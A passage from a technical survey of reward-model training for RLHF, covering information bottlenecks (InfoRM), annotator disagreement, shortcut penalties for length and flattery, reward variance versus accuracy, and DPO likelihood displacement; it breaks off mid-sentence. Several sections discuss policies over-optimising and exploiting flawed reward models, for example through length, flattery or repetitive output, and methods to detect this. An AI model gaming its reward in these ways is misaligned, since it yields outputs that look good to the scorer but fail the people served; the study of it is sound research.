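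The added pairs contain no new human judgements. They train the head to treat responses with similar hidden states as similarly good. This only works if the noise doesn't change which response is better. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward difference in a synthetic pair is at least the original difference minus an error, which grows with the reconstruction error and with the noise's standard deviation times the square root of the number of dimensions. At their preferred noise variance of 0.01, that product is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. At a variance of 1 it is 4, and the results were much worse.

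Each reward model chose one of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the choice. On Helpful-Harmless, the average score rose from 1.43 with the original pairs to 2.20 with eight times as many. Fine-tuning the whole model on eight times as much generated text gave 1.93, and producing that text took 3.6 hours instead of 0.2. The learned compression matters, because adding noise directly to the hidden states gave only 1.46.

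This result supports the view that pretraining already supplies much of the representation, because the backbone stays frozen. But the result comes from training with very few labels, where that view is most plausible. With more labels, fine-tuning the backbone may work better, as it did in the GRM experiments. Tao and colleagues found that their synthetic pairs still helped with up to 50,000 real ones, but that comparison also used a frozen backbone.

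The reward model's hidden states can also help during policy training. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (Li, Fu and Guo, 2026) samples eight responses to a prompt, as in GRPO, and adjusts their scores so that responses with similar hidden states get closer scores. If two responses have almost identical hidden states but scores of 2 and 5, and the other six have hidden states very different from theirs, the two scores become 3 and 4 at the method's usual strength. GRPO then calculates advantages from the adjusted scores.

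The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark judged by a language model, rose from 36.3% to 42.9% with Qwen 2.5 7B and from 34.9% to 37.6% with Llama 3 8B. The paper includes the kind of controls missing from Nath and colleagues' paper. Grouping responses by their scores alone gave almost no benefit, and using the policy's hidden states gave only part of the gain. Shuffling the reward model's hidden states among the responses produced a worse policy than ordinary GRPO. The experiments used an existing reward model trained without any contrastive loss, so its hidden states already held useful information that its scores left out.

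## Whether a reward model should keep more information or less

A reward model's hidden states may hold useful information that its scores leave out, which would be a reason to let more of it through. They also carry distractions such as length and tone, just as an encoder that stores the whole picture also stores the video playing behind a simulated robot. Some researchers therefore argue that training should remove whatever the score doesn't need.

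### An information bottleneck

In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put a narrow layer between the hidden state and the score. If X is a pair of responses with their prompt, Y is the preference label and S is the output of the narrow layer, the objective is

maximise I(S; Y) − β·I(X; S | Y)

Here, I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards features that predict the label. The second penalises information in the features about the responses that the label doesn't already provide, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

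Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for text, so InfoRM trains on a bound. For each of 128 or so latent features, the encoder outputs a mean m and a spread d, and training draws a random value s = m + d·ε, where ε is standard normal noise. A small network turns the values into a score. The loss is

L = −log σ(r(s_c) − r(s_r)) + β·(KL_c + KL_r)

The first part is the usual Bradley-Terry loss on the noisy features. KL_c and KL_r measure how far the distributions for the chosen and rejected responses are from a standard normal distribution, which contains no information about the response. For one feature with mean m and standard deviation d, this distance is ½(m² + d² − 1 − log d²).

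Suppose a feature records the prompt's topic with m = 1 and d = 0.5. Its penalty is 0.82 per response, so with β = 0.1 it adds 0.16 to the loss for the pair. Both responses have the same topic, so the feature can't help rank them. Training therefore lowers the loss by returning the feature to m = 0 and d = 1, where the penalty is zero.

Length is harder to remove, because longer responses may win more often than shorter ones. Suppose every pair has one long and one short response, the long one wins in a fraction p of pairs, and no other cue is available. An inequality from information theory implies that encoding length can lower the loss only if (2p − 1)² is greater than β. The threshold for p is about 66% when β = 0.1 and about 52% when β = 0.001. The bottleneck therefore removes weak cues and keeps strong ones, whether or not they reflect quality. The loss can only measure relevance to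 the labels, although Miao and colleagues describe InfoRM as filtering out information irrelevant to human preferences.

### Policies trained with InfoRM

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a 7-billion-parameter gold model stood in for human judges. They trained reward models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on its labels, and in one version they flipped a quarter of the labels. With the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's gold score fell late in PPO training while the reward model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both kept rising. A small KL penalty made training with the ordinary model more stable, but penalties above 0.001 limited the policy's improvement, and InfoRM did better than the ordinary model at every penalty tested.

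They then trained Vicuna 7B on human judgements from the Helpful-Harmless dataset and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. On helpfulness prompts, the InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 12.0%. Against the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, it won 49.0% and lost 19.5%. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, came closest to InfoRM. InfoRM won 41.1% of comparisons with it and lost 25.5% on these prompts, but won only 30.3% and lost 29.2% on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions from other sources.

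Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They repeated the comparison with four language models and added a penalty, explained below, on unusual latent features. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty; the rest were ties.

| Language model | Helpful prompts, InfoRM | Helpful prompts, InfoRM and latent penalty | Harmless prompts, InfoRM | Harmless prompts, InfoRM and latent penalty |
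|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.4 to 9.9 | 66.3 to 9.6 | 34.9 to 28.4 | 42.8 to 16.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5 to 9.1 | 76.1 to 8.8 | 37.6 to 32.9 | 45.2 to 20.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.1 to 12.1 | 71.2 to 6.9 | 25.1 to 27.3 | 42.1 to 18.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 62.1 to 14.7 | 64.8 to 11.3 | 29.7 to 37.8 | 33.9 to 27.1 |

InfoRM alone did much better than the KL penalty on helpfulness prompts, but it did worse with two of the four models on harmlessness prompts, which invite unsafe answers. These results show that the policy still needed a constraint even with a better reward model, although Miao and colleagues write that InfoRM "consistently outperforms" existing reward models.

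InfoRM improved the reward models' accuracy mainly out of distribution. On held-out pairs about helpfulness, it was within 0.3 points of the ordinary model. On RewardBench, it gained 3.8 points with Llama 2, 2.2 with Llama 3, 2.1 with Mistral and 1.2 with Qwen 2.5. The ordinary Qwen model was already the most accurate of the four, so the bottleneck may help less with better backbones.

Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter responses than policies trained with the ordinary reward model, which fits the claim that the bottleneck weakens length bias. But InfoRM gained only 0.4 to 1.2 points on RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style. If InfoRM helped mainly by ignoring style, it should have gained more on RM-Bench.

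### Outliers as a sign of over-optimisation

InfoRM's narrow layer may also help developers notice over-optimisation. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were repetitive, off-topic or needlessly cautious. In InfoRM's latent space, the flagged responses lay far from those the language model gave before reinforcement learning, while most normal responses stayed close. In an ordinary reward model's hidden states, outliers were often normal responses.

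The 2024 paper grouped a policy's responses into clusters and measured each cluster's distance from the nearest original response. The 2025 extension instead uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the original responses vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1 along one latent feature and 0.1 along another. A shift of 0.5 from their mean gives a distance of 0.5 along the first feature but 5 along the second. If the two features are independent and normally distributed, 88% of the original responses would be at a distance of 0.5 or more, but only about four in a million would be at 5 or more.

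Miao and colleagues count the share of responses with a probability below 1%. In training runs with the ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Using it to decide when to stop training produced a better policy with that reward model than the KL penalty did. The probabilities shouldn't be read literally, because before computing them the researchers discard original responses that are far from the centre and apply a transformation that makes flagged responses stand out more.

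The latent penalty lowers the reward by γ times the Mahalanobis distance. It allows the wording to change as long as the latent features stay in their usual range, whereas the KL penalty discourages any change in token probabilities, even a harmless rewording. With InfoRM as the reward model, the latent penalty beat the KL penalty for all four language models, by 34 to 46 percentage points on helpfulness prompts but by only 4 to 6 points on harmlessness prompts.

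Miao and colleagues also argue that the penalty is equivalent to pessimism, meaning that the policy maximises the worst score consistent with the preference data. Their proof assumes a linear reward head and preference pairs generated by the original model. Neither assumption held in their experiments, where the head had several layers and the pairs came from an existing dataset.

Low outlier counts are weak evidence that the penalty works, because the penalty reduces the same distance used to identify outliers. The GPT-4 comparisons are better evidence. The penalty can't distinguish a strange response that exploits the reward model from one that is unusually good.

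### When annotators disagree

All of this assumes that a correct score exists. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study what happens when annotators want different things and the developer pools their labels. They compare a reward model with an ideal predictor that knows how often annotators prefer each response to each other one. The reward model's extra loss splits exactly into two parts:

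extra loss = E[KL(p ‖ p_φ)] + E[KL(p_φ ‖ q)]

Here p is the true probability that an annotator prefers one response to another, and p_φ is its average over all pairs that look the same to the features φ. The reward model's prediction q is σ applied to the difference between its scores for the two responses. The first part is the embedding loss, the information the features discard. The second is the agreement cost, which remains if no set of scores can reproduce the pooled preferences.

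Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer. Forty per cent of annotators strongly prefer brevity and value the answers at 8, 4 and 0. The other 60% mildly prefer detail and value them at 0, 1 and 2. If each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled probability that short beats medium is

0.4·σ(4) + 0.6·σ(−1) ≈ 0.554

Medium also beats long with a probability of 0.554, but long beats short with a probability of 0.529. The mild group often picks the shorter answer when two answers are close in length, but rarely does so when one is short and the other long. Each group ranks the lengths consistently, but the pooled majority preferences form a cycle. For any set of scores, the three log-odds around the cycle add up to 0, but here they add up to 0.55.

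The table shows the extra loss in thousandths, averaged over the three pairs, with the best possible scores for each set of features.

| What the features can distinguish | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.47 | 0 | 4.47 |
| The long answer from the other two | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| All three answers | 0 | 4.18 | 4.18 |

Richer features replace one kind of loss with the other. When the features distinguish all three answers, the best scores put the short answer slightly above the medium one and the medium one slightly above the long one. The reward model therefore ranks the short answer above the long one, although a small majority of annotators prefer the long one.

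The total still falls in this example. In general, richer features can't raise the best achievable loss on the same preferences, because the network can give the same scores as before without using the added features. Dong and colleagues conclude that the largest representation may be worse than a medium-sized one, but their lower bounds don't establish this. The bounds show only that the two parts move in opposite directions.

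Experiments appear to support keeping an intermediate amount of information. They used joke ratings from Jester, rankings of sushi types from the Sushi dataset, and human judgements of chat responses from MT-Bench. A small pretrained sentence encoder supplied the features, and items with indistinguishable features received the same score. As the number of dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

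If each larger set of features contains the smaller ones, a rise in the total means the scores weren't optimal. Dong and colleagues fitted them by gradient descent, which may have stopped further from the optimum when there were more groups. None of the experiments trained a language model as a reward model. They show that real preferences contain disagreement that no single score can fit, but they don't show that developers should shrink the features.

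### DPO and repeated training

The same split applies to DPO, because its implicit reward is also a single number per response. The paper's lower bound for DPO multiplies the squared embedding error by 8, while its bound for reward models multiplies it by 2. The 8 must be a mistake, because with no features, the example's embedding loss is only about twice the squared error. In the DPO experiments, the researchers kept the policy fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so they had even less reason to expect those scores to be optimal.

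Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the features and the reward together would produce the right balance. In their model, each round fits both to the current responses and then makes high-scoring responses more common, in proportion to exp(βr). They prove that neither the embedding error nor the frequency of preference cycles has to fall from one round to the next. The process can stop only when every remaining response has the same score. In a simulation of ten rounds, the total extra loss rose.

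If two responses start out equally common and keep scores of 1 and 0, then with β = 1 the better one makes up 73% of the data after one round and 88% after two, and nothing in the process counteracts this shift. But developers usually train the backbone and the reward head together on a fixed set of pairs, and the KL penalty later keeps the policy near its starting point. The result is therefore a reason for caution about repeatedly collecting data from an unconstrained policy, not about ordinary joint training.

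The disagreement in the example could disappear if the reward model also received information about which group each annotator belonged to. It could then learn two consistent rankings, one for each group. The developer would then have to decide which group's ranking the policy should follow.

### Length, tone and flattery

A cue can also mislead the reward model when annotators agree with each other. If the better answers in the training pairs are usually longer and more agreeable, the model can lower its Bradley-Terry loss by basing the score on quality, length or agreement with the user. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) treats length and agreement as shortcuts, like the backgrounds that image classifiers use to recognise objects. A reward model that relies on them does well on similar test pairs but fails where the better answer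 is shorter or corrects the user.

Their method, PRISM, requires the developer to list the shortcuts in advance. A simple rule can measure length, and a language model can rate tone or flattery. PRISM then changes the loss in two ways:

L = −log σ(r_c − r_r − λ₁·K) + λ₂·R

K is close to 1 if the two responses have similar shortcut features and close to 0 if they differ widely. Subtracting K means that pairs the shortcuts can't separate need a larger score difference. Suppose λ₁ = 1 and the chosen response already scores 1 point higher. The loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.50 if the responses are equally long, but only 0.27 if their lengths are very different. Training therefore depends more on pairs in which something other than length must explain the preference.

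R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each shortcut feature within a batch. A correlation of 0.6 with length adds 0.36·λ₂ to the loss. Unlike InfoRM's bottleneck, this term penalises a shortcut even if the shortcut predicts the labels well.

Ye and colleagues report that PRISM made reward models more accurate on several out-of-distribution tests and made the resulting policies less dependent on shortcuts. But some questions need long answers, which the reward model may undervalue if the correlation penalty makes its scores uncorrelated with length. The method also can't remove a shortcut that nobody listed.

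### Compression and text prediction

The Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) uses a text loss to keep the backbone predicting text, which preserves information in the hidden state, while InfoRM limits how much of that information can affect the score. A reward model could use both despite their apparent conflict, because the two losses act on different parts of the network. A language head would read all 4,096 entries of the hidden state, and a bottleneck would pass only 128 numbers to the reward head.

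GRM is meant to stop an untrained reward head from damaging the backbone, while InfoRM is meant to stop the score from depending on details that don't help predict the label. But both produce larger gains out of distribution than in distribution, so both may just limit overfitting. InfoRM's baselines don't include GRM. Comparing four reward models, with neither loss, each loss alone, and both together, would help show whether the methods correct the same failure. If the combination did no better than the stronger method alone, they probably do.

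The number of labels should matter too. GRM's advantage on RewardBench shrank as the training set grew, which would make sense if more labels help repair early damage to the backbone. But more labels from the same annotators wouldn't remove a strong preference for length, because every new batch would contain it. Neither text prediction nor compression corrects this bias, so developers would need something like PRISM's penalty, or new pairs in which the better answer is shorter.

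## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Most of the language experiments so far evaluate an objective by the reward model's accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. But the goal is a better policy, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always train one. Benchmark pairs usually come from other language models, so a reward model can be accurate on them and still be inaccurate on the responses that the policy writes during training. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast the policy learns.

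When a developer uses the reward model only to pick the best of several responses, the size of the score gaps and the course of training don't matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and best-of-16 performance across 113 reward models.

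The same benchmark predicted PPO results much less accurately. Low scores identified the weakest of 17 reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies. High-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy if they came from a different base model than the policy did. Nath and colleagues' contrastive reward model also helped much less under PPO than in best-of-50 sampling.

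### Reward variance in a small example

Razin and colleagues measure the distance between scores by the reward variance,

Var = E[(r(x, y) − V)²]

where the policy writes the responses y and V is its average score on the prompt x. The variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. It therefore depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt: an excellent one with a true quality of 1, a good one with 0.8 and a bad one with 0. It chooses them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so its average quality is 0.36. The policy has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes each logit by

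η·π(y)·(r(y) − V)

The table shows one step with η = 1 for two reward models. Each list of three numbers gives the values for the excellent, good and bad responses, in that order.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 | 0.8, 1, 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Average score V | 0.506 | 0.36 |
| Reward variance | 0.000064 | 0.198 |
| Changes in the logits | +0.0028, +0.0008, −0.0036 | +0.088, +0.128, −0.216 |
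| New probabilities | 0.201, 0.200, 0.599 | 0.235, 0.245, 0.520 |
| New average quality | 0.361 | 0.431 |

Model B ranks the two better responses in the wrong order, but it improves the policy nearly 60 times as much as model A does in this step. With enough training, model A would produce the better policy, because the policy would settle on the excellent response instead of the good one, which it would reach under model B with a quality of 0.8.

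### Why low variance makes learning slow

Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for language models. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The minimum time to improve either true quality or the reward model's own score scales as the variance to the power −1/3, however accurate the reward model is. Cutting the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. For policies with a separate logit for each response, as in the example, the exponent is −1/2. The two variances in the example differ by a factor of 3,100, whose square root is about 56, close to the ratio of the gains.

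The proof starts from the size of the gradient. If the responses that the policy is likely to write all have nearly the same score, r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them. A response with a very different score adds little to the gradient if its probability π(y) is tiny. The gradient is therefore small at the start, and Razin and colleagues show that it can't grow quickly because the higher derivatives are small too. The policy's parameters then barely move, so its average reward can't change much under any reward function.

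The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps. It also gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning or learning in the right direction.

Multiplying all of model A's scores by 50 would make the policy in the example learn quickly from them if developers could compute the gradient exactly. In practice, they estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, and multiplying the scores also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Razin and colleagues report that rescaling didn't change the pattern of results in preliminary experiments.

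### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. They also built a reward model that ranked responses perfectly but with small gaps between their scores, by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts.

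The table shows three of the five trained reward models, plus the constructed one and ArmoRM. Razin and colleagues put all the scores on a common overall scale before measuring the variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
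| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained policies with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's score with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. True quality improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model with small gaps than with less accurate models. During roughly the first full pass through the training prompts, one of the trained reward models worked better than ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM defined true quality in this experiment. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

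After half a pass through the training data, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality, while accuracy on the policy's responses had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only six reward models, including the one built to rank perfectly but train the policy slowly, which helps explain the negative correlation. In four variants of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41.

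The slow training with the constructed model may also depend on RLOO, since GRPO's rescaling within each group would largely undo the shrinking of ArmoRM's scores. Comparing the trained reward models is more relevant to ordinary practice. Of the five, the model trained only on UltraFeedback responses had the highest accuracy on that dataset but the lowest on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that such models were poor at training policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

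### Different policies, different reward models

The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin and colleagues therefore tested four public reward models on several policies. The table shows the average increase in ArmoRM's score over three runs.

| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
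|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model depends on the policy, but RewardBench scores were still somewhat informative. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest score of the four at 90.9, came first for four of the six policies, though its lead on one of them is within the noise. One exception also depended on the training algorithm. When the researchers replaced RLOO with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B went from first to last on Llama 3.2 1B, with all four reward models close together.

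High reward variance speeds up learning from a poor reward model as well as from a good one. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it always produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and the policies trained with it came last or second to last in true quality every time.

### Why some errors do no harm

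Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, even though wrong rankings can affect training differently. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same softmax update to show that some errors have little effect and others help. An error on a response that the policy almost never generates has little effect because the update multiplies that effect by the response's probability, π(y).

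An error in the reward model can help training. Suppose the policy in the earlier example gives the excellent response a probability of 0.02, the good one 0.70 and the bad one 0.28. With correct scores, one step lowers the probability of the excellent response to 0.019, because the common good response gains faster. If the reward model wrongly gives the good response a score of 0, the probability of the excellent one rises to 0.021 instead. Average quality drops slightly at first, but the policy doesn't get stuck on the good response. Shang and colleagues proved that such an error can shorten training by an arbitrarily long time if the best response is rare enough.

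They then designed a measure of accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the reward model scores all the rejected responses below the policy's average. They tested it by training four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted gains in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those gains never reached 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

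Larger experiments also show that reward models with similar accuracy can train very different policies. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models performed similarly on benchmarks, but a Qwen3 8B policy kept improving with one and collapsed with the other. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make the policy write longer responses, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable and trained a better policy.

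### Probing what the reward model represents

If accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, the model's hidden states might be a better one. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called MRMBench to test this. It trains a linear classifier on a frozen reward model's final hidden state to predict how people or other judges rated a response. The six tasks cover harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each with about 10,000 to 15,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples.

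The MRMBench paper compared its probes with policy results by training ten reward models, using two Llama backbones and five amounts of preference data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. It then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For every dimension, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. The correlation with overall win rate was 0.89 for MRMBench, 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench.

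These results show that probes can help choose among similar reward models, but not that better representations caused the better policies. More preference data or a larger backbone could improve the probe results, the reward head and the policy. With only ten reward models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.6 to 0.97, so MRMBench may not predict better than RM-Bench. The policy receives only the score, so information in the hidden state helps it only if the reward head uses that information.

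Huo and colleagues came closer to a causal test by using the hidden states during PPO. They grouped the hidden states of rated examples into clusters and discarded any new response that was far from all of them, because they assumed its score was unreliable. The policy's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number of responses at random lowered it to 54.3%, so the benefit didn't come from training on fewer responses.

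### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may drift towards responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M to reduce this mismatch. In R2M, an attention layer combines the reward model's hidden state with the policy's hidden states for the same response. The combined features start with zero weight, which increases during training.

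After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. It trains only the attention layer and the reward head on these pairs, with no new human labels. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% |
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 28.4% |
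| RLOO with a reward head retrained on its own rankings | 31.0% |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5% |
| R2M with random noise instead of the policy's hidden states | 25.4% |

Retraining the head accounts for 2.6 points of the 6.1-point gain, so the policy's hidden states and the extra layer account for at most 3.5. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%, so accuracy and policy quality improved together here.

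The noise control shows that the added features must contain something useful, but noise also damages the features the reward model already had. A better control would use hidden states from the policy before training. These would contain the same kind of information but stay fixed as the policy changes, so they would test whether updating the features along with the policy matters.

R2M also adds a loss meant to widen the gaps between scores, which would raise the reward variance. As written, the loss can't do this directly, because the formula first subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 therefore give the same loss as 10, 20, 30 and 40. The loss favours groups in which one response stands out from the rest. Removing it lowered the win rate from 34.5% to 32.3%, so it seems to help, but probably for a different reason.

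### When less variation helps

Li and colleagues' representation-aware advantage estimation improves the policy while reducing the variation in scores within each group, which seems to contradict the case for high variance. It brings the scores of responses with similar hidden states closer together. The method helped even with RLOO, raising Qwen 2.5 7B's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 35.9% to 39.5%. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which is how GRPO could compensate for the smaller differences in score.

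This is probably because some of the variation is noise. The adjustment mostly preserved the original ranking, reversing the order of only 6.25% of pairs across 120 groups of responses. Moving all the scores in a group towards their mean brought little or no benefit. A useful reward model needs to give very different scores to good and bad responses, but not to responses of similar quality.

The benefit was largest in groups whose scores varied most. In groups with a standard deviation above 7.5 under ordinary GRPO, the average reward rose by 10.4, while in groups below 2.5 it fell by 1.4. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because a group can have a high standard deviation by chance if it contains a few unusually bad responses. The gains were also smaller with Eurus-RM-7B, a reward model whose hidden states were less closely related to its scores. That fits the idea that representation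 quality matters, but the comparison includes only three reward models, which also differ in other ways.

### What a test of a representation objective must measure

A study that reports only the reward model's accuracy can miss both benefits and harms to the policy. A contrastive loss might speed up learning by moving the scores of good and bad responses further apart without changing their order. An information bottleneck pulls the features of all responses towards the same distribution, which might narrow useful gaps between scores even if accuracy improves.

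A study provides evidence about policies only if it trains them with reward models that have the same backbone, preference pairs and amount of training, and differ only in the auxiliary loss. A mismatched-target control would show whether the content of the loss matters. The study also needs to train each version of the reward model from several random seeds, not just repeat the policy runs.

The study should measure each reward model's accuracy and reward variance on the policy's own responses, both at the start and as the policy changes. These measurements would help explain the outcome, which should be the policy's quality as assessed by people, checkable answers or a judge not used in training. The study should measure quality throughout training and at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, since a reward model that improves the policy quickly at first may lead to over-optimisation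 later. It should also include policies from more than one model family, and both an algorithm that rescales scores within each group and one that doesn't.

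## Language-modelling losses added when the policy is trained on preferences

An auxiliary loss on the reward model affects the policy only through the reward model's scores. Developers can also add an auxiliary loss to the policy's own training, usually one that trains it to keep predicting text. In the Generalizable Reward Model, a text loss can improve the scores only by changing the hidden states, because the language head isn't used to compute them. But a policy generates its responses with the language head, so a text loss could help by keeping certain responses likely, even if the features in the hidden states don't improve.

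### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that PPO made GPT-3 more helpful but worse on several public benchmarks. They called this cost an alignment tax. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage and maximised

E[r(x, y) − β·log(π(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ·E[log π(text)]

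The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's responses, and the second is over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time.

The table shows scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

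| Benchmark | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the pretraining text recovered more than 70% of the performance PPO had lost on each benchmark, and human judges liked the responses about as much as before. But it also brought back some of GPT-3's faults. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, PPO raised the smallest model's share of true answers from 31% to 55%, and adding the pretraining text lowered it to 30%. For the largest model, the share fell only from 76% to 71%.

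Increasing the KL penalty didn't work as well as including pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues removed the pretraining text from the smallest model's training and raised the KL coefficient, β, to as much as 2, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still didn't recover, and the reward fell sharply. With pretraining text, the scores recovered when the coefficient on its loss, γ, was 20 or more.

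The likely reason is that the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with its reference only on responses to customers' prompts, so it can stay near zero while the policy changes how it answers questions about a passage. Pretraining text includes many passages, questions and translations, so the pretraining term trains the policy directly on those tasks. This would explain the recovery even if the features did not improve.

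The extra loss also made training more stable. Without it, the two smaller models diverged in every run with a learning rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁶, while runs with the extra loss were less sensitive to the learning rate. Part of its benefit may therefore come from better optimisation, as the sceptics suggest for control tasks.

### How DPO can make the preferred response less likely

DPO's loss depends only on how much the log-probability of the chosen response has changed relative to that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 if the chosen response's log-probability rises by 4 and the rejected one's falls by 6, but also if they fall by 5 and 15 respectively. In the second case, the policy has become about 148 times less likely to write the chosen response, although the loss has dropped from its starting value of 0.69.

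Chosen responses often become less likely during preference training. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports this on both training and test pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became less likely again in each of the next three passes.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the effect likelihood displacement and demonstrates it by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes". When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

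The output vectors explain how a word with the opposite meaning can gain probability. Suppose they differ only along one direction, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of their difference, −1 − (−2) = 1. A move of 2 changes the logit of "Never" by −4, of "No" by −2 and of "Yes" by +2. If the three probabilities were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.004, 0.24 and 0.76. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the policy usually answers "Yes".

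For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden states along each response, giving H_c for the chosen one and H_r for the rejected one, and compute

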